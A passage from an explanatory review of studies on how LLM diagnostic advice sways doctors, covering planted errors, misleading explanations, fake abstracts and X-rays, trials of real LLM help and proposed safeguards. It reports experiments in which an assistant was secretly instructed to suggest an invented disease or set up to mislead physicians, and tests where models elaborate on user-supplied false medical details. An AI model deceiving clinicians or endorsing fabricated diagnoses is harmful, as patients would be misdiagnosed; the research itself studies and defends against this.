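| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half the cases in the second group contained no planted error. If the errors did harm only in the three altered cases, the unadjusted fall of 14.4 points in top diagnoses amounts to about 29 points per altered case. If they also affected only the 70% of doctors who consulted the AI, the fall was about 41 points among those doctors. Both figures are rough because the harm may have spread to the unaltered cases, for example if a doctor who caught one error then ignored good advice on the next case.

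Doctors were randomly assigned to see the errors or not, so the errors almost certainly caused the lower scores. The Lille comparison between beginners and experienced doctors was not randomized, so other differences between the two groups could have affected its results.

Planting errors doesn't show how often they occur in practice, because the researchers choose how many to plant. If 2% of a hospital's AI recommendations contained an error this serious, and accuracy fell by 29 points in those cases, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.6 points. The AI's good advice could easily make up for that. The Pakistani trial can't show whether it would, because every doctor in it had access to the AI.

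### Students who had little knowledge to fall back on

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave one group of medical students advice that was always wrong. The team randomly divided 111 students into three groups of 37, and each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had finished their foundational courses but hadn't started their main hospital placements.

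One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-generated ones, and the last saw misleading ones of similar length and format. The misleading explanations often began with true statements and drew a false conclusion from them. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the results:

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
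| Share of wrong answers that were the one promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence, on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The fall in correct answers from 21% to 9% looks modest because the students had few correct answers to lose. The effect is clearer in how often they chose the promoted wrong answer. They chose it about 20% of the time without an explanation (0.79 × 0.25) and about 64% of the time with a misleading one (0.91 × 0.70). These figures are the share of answers that were wrong multiplied by the share of those that matched the promoted answer.

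The students without explanations were probably guessing. If each question had five options, which is common in this kind of exam, guessing would give 20% correct answers, and any particular wrong option would get a quarter of the wrong answers. Both figures are close to what the team found. Like a Lille beginner who had never heard of neurocadmiumatosis, these students therefore had little knowledge of their own to check the AI's answer against.

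The result for the correct explanations is harder to understand. Students got 23% of the questions right when shown correct explanations, but followed misleading ones about 64% of the time. If they couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one, they should have followed both about equally often and got about 64% right with the correct ones. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed clearly to one of the options while the correct ones only discussed the disease, but Solan doesn't say.

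Teng and colleagues conclude that AI falsehoods harm novices more than correct guidance helps them. The trial didn't compare the two fairly if the misleading and correct explanations differed in how directly they gave an answer. The finding that misleading explanations steered students towards particular wrong answers is better supported, since it depends only on the comparison with students who saw no explanation.

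Both correct and misleading explanations made the students more confident. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found a related pattern among radiology residents reading mammograms, though without planted errors. After seeing an AI's output, the residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their rating in only 9.7%, and their confidence rose much more often than it fell. Some of these changes could have come from looking at the image twice, since no group did so without the AI.

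The effect of a misleading explanation also depended heavily on the question. For the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of those without an explanation. For the less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%.

### False research and fake X-rays

A doctor who doubts an AI's suggestion may turn to published research, but an LLM can fabricate research too. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. In the study, 20 emergency doctors and trauma surgeons from four German hospitals each read four abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers. GPT-5 had written all of them. Half made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations.

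The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). Yesil writes that they fell for the false ones almost as often as they accepted the true ones, which is a little harsh given the 20-point gap. But the study was too small to establish that the gap was real. The doctors were 1.35 times as likely to say they would act on an accurate abstract as on a false one, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.85. That interval includes 1, the ratio expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

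Even with a ratio of 1.35, a doctor's judgement would do little to separate accurate abstracts from false ones. If 90% of the abstracts a doctor reads are accurate, about 92% of those the doctor would act on would be accurate. In the study itself the figure was only 57%, because the researchers had made half of the abstracts false.

The doctors gave the true and false abstracts similar ratings for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They rated the abstracts they would act on higher for accuracy, precision and structure, and Yesil infers that persuasive writing drove their decisions. The decisions could also have driven the ratings, since a doctor who believes an abstract will naturally rate it as more accurate.

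Doctors understandably struggled with this. An abstract with an invented result can be internally consistent, so careful reading may not expose it. The reader has to know the subject already or look for the underlying study.

Another team faked the patient's images themselves. In a 2026 study in the journal *Radiology*, 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half real and half AI-generated. The images came in two sets, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America. One mixed real X-rays of various parts of the body with images made by ChatGPT. The other contained chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, an image generator from Stanford.

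At first, the radiologists didn't know that any images were fake. They assessed image quality and gave a diagnosis, according to Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays*. The researchers then asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual. Hall (2026) reports in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* that only seven of the 17 (41%) had spotted the AI-generated images. With so few radiologists, the 95% interval runs from 22% to 64%.

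Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists sorted 75% of the images correctly on average. Guessing would have sorted half correctly. The 41% from before the warning is a share of radiologists rather than images, so comparing it with the 75% doesn't show how much the warning improved their performance.

Unlike the doctors in the Lille experiment, the radiologists were not advised to believe anything. They assumed that the X-rays they were shown came from patients, as their work requires. The Lille beginners may have similarly assumed that the disease names they were shown referred to real diseases.

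### Wrong ratings from a trusted system

The best evidence on experience comes from the mammography experiment that Kim and colleagues cited in Munich. Dratsch and colleagues published it in *Radiology* in 2023, before most of the work on LLMs in diagnosis. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The category helps decide what happens next, from routine screening to a biopsy.

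The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact there was no such product, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the right category:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall |
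|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. The most experienced radiologists did better than the others when it was wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The moderately experienced radiologists did barely better than the beginners on the same mammograms.

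These falls in accuracy probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against accuracy with right suggestions, which may have been higher than the radiologists would have managed alone. This affects the comparison between levels of experience less, since all three groups did about equally well with right suggestions.

More recently, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* that an AI set up to mislead 225 physicians in their own field raised harmful decisions from 2% to 49%. They found no clear protection from clinical experience.

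### Why experts might catch a fake disease but follow a wrong rating

In Lille, none of the 15 more experienced doctors listed the invented disease, but in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists often gave the wrong rating after a wrong suggestion. Experience may help most when the error looks strange, which would explain both results.

"Neurocadmiumatosis" looks strange to a specialist, who would expect to have heard of it, but a wrong BI-RADS category looks familiar because radiologists who read mammograms use the categories daily. A suggestion of category 4 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. To reject it, the radiologist has to disagree with the AI about what the image shows, and mammograms are often ambiguous enough for two competent radiologists to disagree.

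In such a disagreement, it can be reasonable to defer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an expert working alone rates 80% of mammograms correctly. After seeing ten correct suggestions in a row, the expert believes that the AI is right 90% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, then out of 100 mammograms:

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
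| Only the expert is right | 8 | 24 |
| Only the AI is right | 18 | 14 |

If an AI is 90% accurate, an expert who disagrees with it should usually defer to it, since in such cases the AI is more than twice as likely to be right. But the suggestions in the experiment were right on only 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. At that rate, the expert should have trusted their own reading. The ten correct suggestions at the start misled the radiologists about the system's reliability, and they could correct that impression only by recognising the errors as they came up.

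An expert can doubt an invented disease because the name is unfamiliar, without having to prove that the image shows something else. Beginners can't rely on this because they don't recognize many real disease names either.

If this is right, experience should make a bigger difference with invented diseases than with real but wrong suggestions. The results are consistent with this, since acceptance in Lille went from 69% among beginners to none among the others, while in the mammography experiment the fall shrank with experience only from about 60 points to 37. But the tasks were very different. The radiologists had to settle on one category, so following a wrong suggestion meant giving up their own answer, while the Lille doctors could add the AI's suggestion below theirs and give up almost nothing. That may be partly why so many beginners accepted it, and it makes the experienced doctors'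 refusal more striking.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), which examined errors that the researchers had not planted, offers some support from outside these experiments. Clinicians checking AI-written hospital discharge summaries removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Like an invented disease, an unsupported addition is something the reader knows shouldn't be there, though the two are not quite the same. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is usually a real medical term in a place where a medical term belongs.

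"Neurocadmiumatosis" may have been easy for an expert to recognize as fake. An invented subtype of a well-known disease would be harder to dismiss, because researchers keep dividing old diseases into new subtypes and no specialist keeps up with all of them. The expert's advantage probably depends on how likely they would be to know of the disease if it were real.

### Do courses and warnings help?

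The Pakistani trial is the most direct evidence on training in AI, and it is discouraging. The doctors had spent 20 hours, a lot of time for a working doctor, on a course that dealt specifically with judging an LLM's output. The planted errors still lowered their scores substantially.

But the trial doesn't show that the course was useless. All 44 doctors had taken it, and untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points on these cases, or 30. To find out, the researchers would have needed to give the same good and bad advice to doctors who hadn't taken the course and compare how many points each group lost. Even with another 44 doctors, the estimated difference would have been uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

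The content of a course probably matters more than its length. A doctor who learns that LLMs sometimes make things up still doesn't know which advice is wrong. In the mammography illustration above, the expert knew that the AI was wrong 10% of the time and had good reason to follow it anyway.

In an older study, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, researchers asked some physicians to judge whether an AI's list of possible diagnoses was right, hoping this would make them more careful, but their accuracy didn't improve. The physicians overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and no one told them they were wrong. Asking people to think about how much they trust a system may not help much if they get no feedback on how often it fails.

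Warnings are much easier to provide than courses, and many AI products already carry one. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the effect of such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases that fitted two diagnoses about equally well, and chose one diagnosis for each. The student then saw an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. About half of the students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

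The notice made no detectable difference. Students switched in 15.3% of cases without it and 15.9% with it. The paper's title is a bit too strong, though, because the 95% interval means the notice could have cut switching to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. Kıyak and colleagues also point out that the students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments, so they may already have been too sceptical for a notice to add much. And since the cases were ambiguous by design, switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, so the trial measured how far students followed the AI rather than how well they caught its errors.

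The radiologists looking for fake X-rays had a far more useful warning, because they knew what kind of fake to look for and that the images included some. A comparable warning in Lille would have been "one of these diseases may not exist". With only a general notice about mistakes, doctors have to work out for themselves what to check. The specific warning would probably have helped the beginners, since they could have looked up every name they didn't recognise, but none of these experiments tested it.

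Specific warnings cause many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose that one X-ray in 1,000 is fake and that a radiologist who has been warned about fakes judges 75% of real images and 75% of fakes correctly. Out of 100,000 X-rays, the radiologist would catch 75 of the 100 fakes but would also suspect 24,975 real ones. Only about one suspicion in 334 would be right, and most radiologists would soon stop acting on them. A specific warning about made-up diseases would work much better, because looking up a name takes a minute or two and rarely raises a false alarm about a real disease.

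Whether doctors think about a case before they see an AI's advice may matter more than a course or a warning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before thinking about the case themselves. This may help explain why the students in Kıyak's trial, who had to answer before they saw any advice, switched so rarely. The students in Teng's trial were also less advanced, however, which could explain some of the difference between the trials.

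The Lille doctors had also looked at the scans before they talked to the assistant, and most of those who accepted the invented disease still ranked the correct diagnosis first. Forming an opinion early may have helped them keep that first choice. It didn't keep neurocadmiumatosis out of second or third place, where the beginners had no opinion of their own.

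## Trials in which doctors used an LLM's own suggestions

In normal use, an LLM's mistakes are mixed in with suggestions that are often right. Several research teams have tested doctors under these conditions by giving them a model's unaltered answers. These trials can compare the benefits of the advice with its harms, which experiments with planted errors can't do. But the teams mostly chose difficult cases, so the results don't show how an LLM would perform across a hospital's whole workload.

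### Who gains most

Three months before the Lille paper, Le Guellec and a Munich team led by Severin Schramm published in *Radiology* a trial of LLM help with brain MRI. The trial's preprint is titled *The Expertise Paradox*. Each of the 12 readers described the main finding on 40 scans and listed three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then suggested diagnoses based on that reader's description, and the reader could revise the list.

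The brain tumour study mentioned earlier, *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, had a similar second stage. Two board-certified radiologists and three trainees gave their own diagnoses and then saw an LLM's. The table shows how often a reader's three diagnoses included the right one. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* for the Munich trial and from ReachMD for the tumour study. The last column divides the gain by the share of cases the readers missed on their own.

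| Readers | Alone | With the LLM | Gain in points | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich: neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 19.4 | 34% |
| Munich: radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 14.7 | 36% |
| Munich: neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 | 26% |
| Tumours: trainees | 62.5% | 81.1% | 18.6 | 50% |
| Tumours: board-certified radiologists | 80.7% | 90.2% | 9.5 | 49% |

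The least experienced readers gained the most points in both studies. In Munich, the neuroradiologists' gain was about seven of their 160 readings, which could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The evidence that the benefit declines with experience is stronger (p = 0.005).

But much of this pattern is because experts have fewer mistakes to correct. In the tumour study, the LLM cut misses by about half for both trainees and board-certified radiologists. In Munich, the LLM cut them by about a third for both groups of residents and by a quarter for the neuroradiologists. The neuroradiologists had only about 27 misses between them, so the difference between a quarter and a third means little. An LLM may be nearly as likely to supply what an expert missed as what a beginner missed. The tumour figures probably overstate how much the LLMs help, because the LLMs worked from written radiology reports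 that the readers didn't have.

The Munich team also gave each reader's descriptions to two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The three models included the right diagnosis in 78.8% to 83.8% of cases with the neuroradiologists' descriptions, and in 63.2% to 67.1% with the neurology and neurosurgery residents' descriptions of the same scans. They therefore missed it roughly twice as often with the residents' descriptions. Experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions the most correct and complete.

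With GPT-4.1's help, the neurology and neurosurgery residents scored 62.6%, about what they would have scored by handing in a model's list unchanged. The neuroradiologists scored 87.5%, higher than they did alone and higher than any of the models did with their descriptions. The residents didn't necessarily copy the models, since they may have rejected some good suggestions and kept some good ideas of their own.

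### Good advice missed and bad advice accepted

Doctors who don't have an LLM can search the internet, so a fair test of an LLM should compare it with an internet search. The first Munich trial did this with six radiology residents who had two to eleven months of neuroradiology experience. Each diagnosed 20 brain MRI cases with an ordinary internet search and 20 with Perplexity, a search engine that used GPT-4 to write its answers. Kim and colleagues excluded the few cases that a resident could solve without research.

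The residents' three diagnoses included the right one in 70 of 114 cases (61.4%) with the LLM and in 53 of 114 (46.5%) with the ordinary search. They took about seven and a half minutes per case either way and were no more confident with the LLM. When using the LLM, they could also run ordinary searches to check its suggestions, so the trial compared using both tools with using search alone.

Perplexity named an average of 7.6 diseases per case, so the residents still had to choose among them. When the right diagnosis was on the list, they included it in 60 of 73 cases. When it wasn't, they found it themselves in only 10 of 40, though some of those cases were probably hard for anyone. Other errors posed no danger, such as when the tool returned pictures of the prime minister of India to a resident who had asked for sample images of PML, a viral brain infection.

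This design can't show how often the LLM led a resident to drop a right answer, because nobody recorded the residents' diagnoses before they used it. Google's 2023 study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, compared clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses before and after they used an LLM. With the LLM, clinicians added the right diagnosis to 73 lists that had lacked it and dropped it from 11. Clinicians who used an internet search instead added it to 37 and dropped it from 12. That both groups dropped it about equally often suggests that clinicians lose some right answers whenever they reconsider a case, whatever tool they use.

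Chanda and colleagues give the most detailed count of gains and losses. They built CORA, an LLM system that looks up passages in guidelines and textbooks and cites them. In the trial, 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answers.

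Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The cases in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, show how much the citations mattered:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
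| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. Chanda and colleagues consider this a safety risk because many developers add citations to help doctors catch errors.

Trusting the citations was still sensible. In the 144 disagreements where a passage seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times (84%). Even with no supportive passage, it was right in 50 of 75 (67%), yet the physicians usually kept their own answer. Overall, they turned down right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. By these counts, CORA alone was right about 87% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher than their 82.6% if they had copied every answer. They lost more points by relying too little on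 CORA than by relying too much, although the paper's title refers to "false reliance".

That doesn't justify copying the model's answers, because a score weights all errors equally, while some wrong diagnoses may harm patients far more than others. A doctor who always copies also won't catch the model's errors.

The evidence on citations has two weaknesses. The 35% and 92% figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues propose settling the matter with an experiment that randomly pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only share their topic, or contradict them.

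### Persuasive reasons for a wrong answer

The reasons an LLM gives can mislead just as its citations can. In a trial that a Seoul team led by Jiyoung Song published in *Radiology* in August 2026, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from one of two assistants. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right in 76% of cases, while the older GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right in 27%.

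AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* credits the written descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%. But the team also changed the model, so these figures don't show how much the descriptions contributed. The comparison is more useful for studying how readers react to a mostly right assistant and a mostly wrong one.

One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The LLM suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, and described in detail how the mass looked on the CT scan. The team rated the quality of this explanation 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

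Across the whole trial, better explanations made readers less likely to reject right suggestions, but multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. Greater expertise multiplied those odds by 0.54. For a reader who would otherwise accept half of all wrong suggestions, a better explanation would raise that share to about 63%, and greater expertise would lower it to about 35%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the news report doesn't give the size of the difference in quality or expertise behind each ratio.

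The suggestions in the Seoul trial were real diseases, as far as the published examples show. Expertise made doctors there less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but did not come close to preventing it. In Lille, none of the 15 more experienced doctors listed the invented disease. This fits the idea that experts have an extra reason to reject a disease name they have never heard of.

### Why beginners gain and lose the most

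Beginners gained the most from LLM help in Munich, and only beginners accepted the invented disease in Lille, probably for the same reason. A beginner often has no firm candidate for second or third place on the list and takes the model's suggestion, which helps when it is good and does harm when it is false. Similarly, in a large 2026 study of skin diagnosis, the people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it, according to Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

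The Munich gains already include the harm from GPT-4.1's ordinary mistakes. About a third of the lists that models produced from the neurology and neurosurgery residents' descriptions lacked the right diagnosis, and those residents still gained 19 points. So beginners kept from using LLMs would probably miss many diagnoses they would otherwise get right.

But the trial counted a reading as a success if any of the three diagnoses was right. Accuracy could therefore have improved even if many of the second and third diagnoses were bad, as in Lille, where accuracy rose while 18 doctors listed neurocadmiumatosis.

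A senior doctor could help by correcting the resident's description before it goes to the LLM and then checking the list the LLM returns. None of these trials tested this approach, which would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

### Safeguards

Most of the ideas for protecting doctors from an LLM's errors have little testing behind them:

| Safeguard | Tested on doctors? |
|---|---|
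| Step-by-step explanations | Yes, in a randomised trial |
| Giving one's own answer before seeing the AI's | Partly, by changing when people saw the advice |
| A ten-minute tutorial | Yes, but it taught residents to write better questions, not to spot errors |
| Showing the model's confidence | Not separately from other features |
| Warnings about weak or irrelevant citations | No, only proposed |
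| Checking disease names against a medical catalogue | No |

#### Changing how the model explains itself

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2026 randomised trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, making 2,020 assessments in total. The team randomly assigned the radiologists to work without an LLM or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

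| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong or only its diagnosis. In the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave GPT-4's first choice as the diagnosis.

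The result for lists is worrying because doctors usually want a list from such a tool, and the Lille assistant provided one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the reader stops thinking about what might be missing. They cite research finding that people who use fault trees (diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a problem) tend to overlook causes the diagram leaves out.

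One of their cases shows how this could happen. A 59-year-old woman, blind in her right eye for several years, had a mass behind the eye and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4 got this right when it reasoned step by step, but its list of five diagnoses put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma, so any diagnosis a radiologist chose from it would have been wrong.

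Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with lists of diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often (30%) as those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation (25% to 31%). Some of the benefit of the step-by-step format must have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned this way.

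The comparison with lists is also less reliable than it looks from the 2,020 assessments, because they covered only 20 cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases for the list and four for the step-by-step format, so one very tempting wrong answer could change these rates a lot. The radiologists might also have made some of the same mistakes without any advice.

The team also did an analysis limited to cases in which GPT-4's answer and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists did about as well with lists (95.8%) as with step-by-step reasoning (94.0%), compared with 77.6% without an LLM. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this excludes the cases where the format made the most difference. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of the remaining cases, so they provide little evidence about how well radiologists catch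 its errors. In a separate analysis that included all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning.

The skin study found nearly the opposite. Its participants were laypeople and primary care doctors, nearly 800 according to Columbia DBMI. Zewe reports that the doctors did best when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and that LLM-written explanations helped them least. Laypeople deferred to the AI most when the prediction came with an LLM-written explanation, and they found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones.

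The results may differ because the studies had different designs. In the skin study, the explanations accompanied a prediction that another AI model had made, whereas in the radiology trial, asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses. Having a model reason step by step may therefore be a better idea than relying on doctors to find its mistakes by reading the reasoning.

GPT-4 was also about three years old when the radiology paper came out. Spitzer and colleagues accept that lists might work well with a more accurate model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors might check it less carefully because it would usually be right.

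#### Answering first

In the skin study, mentioned earlier, people deferred more to an AI when they saw its advice first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports the resulting suggestion to make users commit to a diagnosis before the AI shows its own.

Doctors who see suggestions late may ignore some good advice as well as some bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but did little once the doctors had formed an opinion.

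The Munich readers gave three diagnoses before seeing the LLM's suggestions, and the residents among them still gained 15 to 19 points, so answering first doesn't always take away much of the benefit. But it doesn't fully protect doctors from wrong suggestions. The physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, and they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

#### A ten-minute tutorial

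In spring 2024, Kim and colleagues tested a tutorial of at most ten minutes on nine medical residents in Munich. Each resident diagnosed ten cases with an ordinary internet search, then ten with Perplexity, then ten more with Perplexity after the tutorial. The three diagnoses they gave per case included the right one in 32.2% of cases with the search, 44.8% with Perplexity before the tutorial and 62.5% after it.

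The tutorial consisted of the template and the advice on detailed descriptions mentioned earlier, plus a few tips such as leaving out irrelevant medical history. Before the tutorial, about a third of the doctors' queries were full instructions and the rest were keywords, as in a Google search. Afterwards, 95% were full instructions.

Every resident first used Perplexity without the tutorial, so practice may explain some of the improvement from 44.8% to 62.5%. A second group that used Perplexity twice without a tutorial would have shown how much.

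The tutorial probably did little to protect residents against false suggestions. It didn't explain how to recognise or check an error, and the share of queries that produced a hallucination hardly changed (4.6% before and 5.7% after). The residents felt high or very high confidence in 54% of cases after the tutorial, up from 31%. Their accuracy rose by nearly as much, so they weren't obviously overconfident. But greater confidence may make residents less inclined to check the tool's answers, which still contain false statements about as often as before.

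Later evidence on training isn't much more encouraging, since planted errors still misled the Pakistani doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. A short lesson that taught one checking habit, such as looking up every unfamiliar disease before writing it down, might do better, but neither the Munich tutorial nor the Pakistani trial tested that.

#### Showing the model's confidence

A model could display a confidence level with each suggestion. In the Seoul trial, the odds that a reader used the advice well were 3.82 times as high when the model's confidence was higher. This may not be evidence that displaying confidence helps, because it's unclear from the news report whether readers saw the confidence levels. Even if they didn't, the link could arise because high-confidence suggestions are more often correct, and correct advice is easier to use well.

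The primary care doctors in the skin study saw a confidence level and did well with it. However, Zewe doesn't mention a group that saw the same prediction without a confidence level, so the benefit may have come from the lack of a distracting explanation.

Showing the model's confidence would also have helped little in Lille, because the model would presumably have followed its hidden instructions and given neurocadmiumatosis a high score.

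#### Checking the evidence and the names

Chanda and colleagues propose that software should warn doctors when it has found only weak evidence, and should show whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a system for clinics with few resources that would detect contradictions, keep a record of its reasoning and let the doctor overrule it. Singh calls for studies with practitioners to test whether the design works.

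The most direct defence against an invented disease would be software that looks up each suggestion in a catalogue of rare diseases, such as Orphanet, and marks any name it can't find before the doctor sees it.

The nearest existing example comes from the training of a model for pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), one LLM judges the tests that another proposes and gives the lowest mark to any that contain invented content. The judge's instructions give "CD1355" as an example of such content. Real CD numbers, which identify molecules on the surface of cells, only run into the hundreds. The marks train the proposing model to stop inventing tests, and no doctor takes part. Because the judge is also an LLM, a plausible invented name could fool it, whereas a catalogue search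 would catch the name.

Software that searched a catalogue of diseases would sometimes mark a real disease as unknown, because doctors use several names for the same disease and a new subtype may take time to appear in any list. Each false alarm would take a minute or two to check, as long as the software marked the name without deleting it.

A bigger limitation is that the check can't catch a real disease that doesn't fit the patient, such as synovial sarcoma in the Seoul case. It also wouldn't have caught any of the 13 false statements from the first Munich trial, since none of them was an invented disease.

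Passing the name check might make a wrong suggestion more convincing. Chanda's physicians became much less sceptical when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and a tick beside a disease's name could have the same effect if doctors took it to mean the diagnosis was right. Researchers could test this by repeating the Lille experiment with two suggestions, neurocadmiumatosis and a real disease that doesn't fit the scan, and showing half of the doctors the name check's results. The check should reduce acceptance of the invented disease, but it might increase acceptance of the real one.

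## Tests of the models: how readily they invent or repeat false diseases

Software that checks disease names is worth building only if models suggest nonexistent diseases often enough to matter. The Lille experiment can't show how often this happens, because the researchers planted the disease through hidden instructions. Outside an experiment, an LLM can repeat a false disease that the user mentioned, that it learned from published text, or that it found online, or it can make one up.

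### Diseases the user mentions first

Most of the tests put an error in the user's prompt. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave six LLMs 300 short patient cases written by physicians, each containing one made-up detail, such as a disease, a symptom or a lab test. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the models hallucinated in 50% to 82.7% of cases.

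The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it endorsed the fake detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. The rates therefore combine confident explanations of imaginary syndromes with answers that only treated the detail as valid. An answer passed if it expressed doubt or left the detail out, so a model could pass without warning the user about it.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes a second round, in which the researchers added one line to the prompt (the text the model receives) to remind the model that the information might be inaccurate. Some of the same researchers later repeated the test on GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, as Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, report:

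| Model | Hallucinated without the caution | Hallucinated with the caution | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o (one of the six) | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 8% | 88% |

Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that the caution cut errors "nearly in half". The average reduction was only a third, but the reduction for both OpenAI models was larger than he said.

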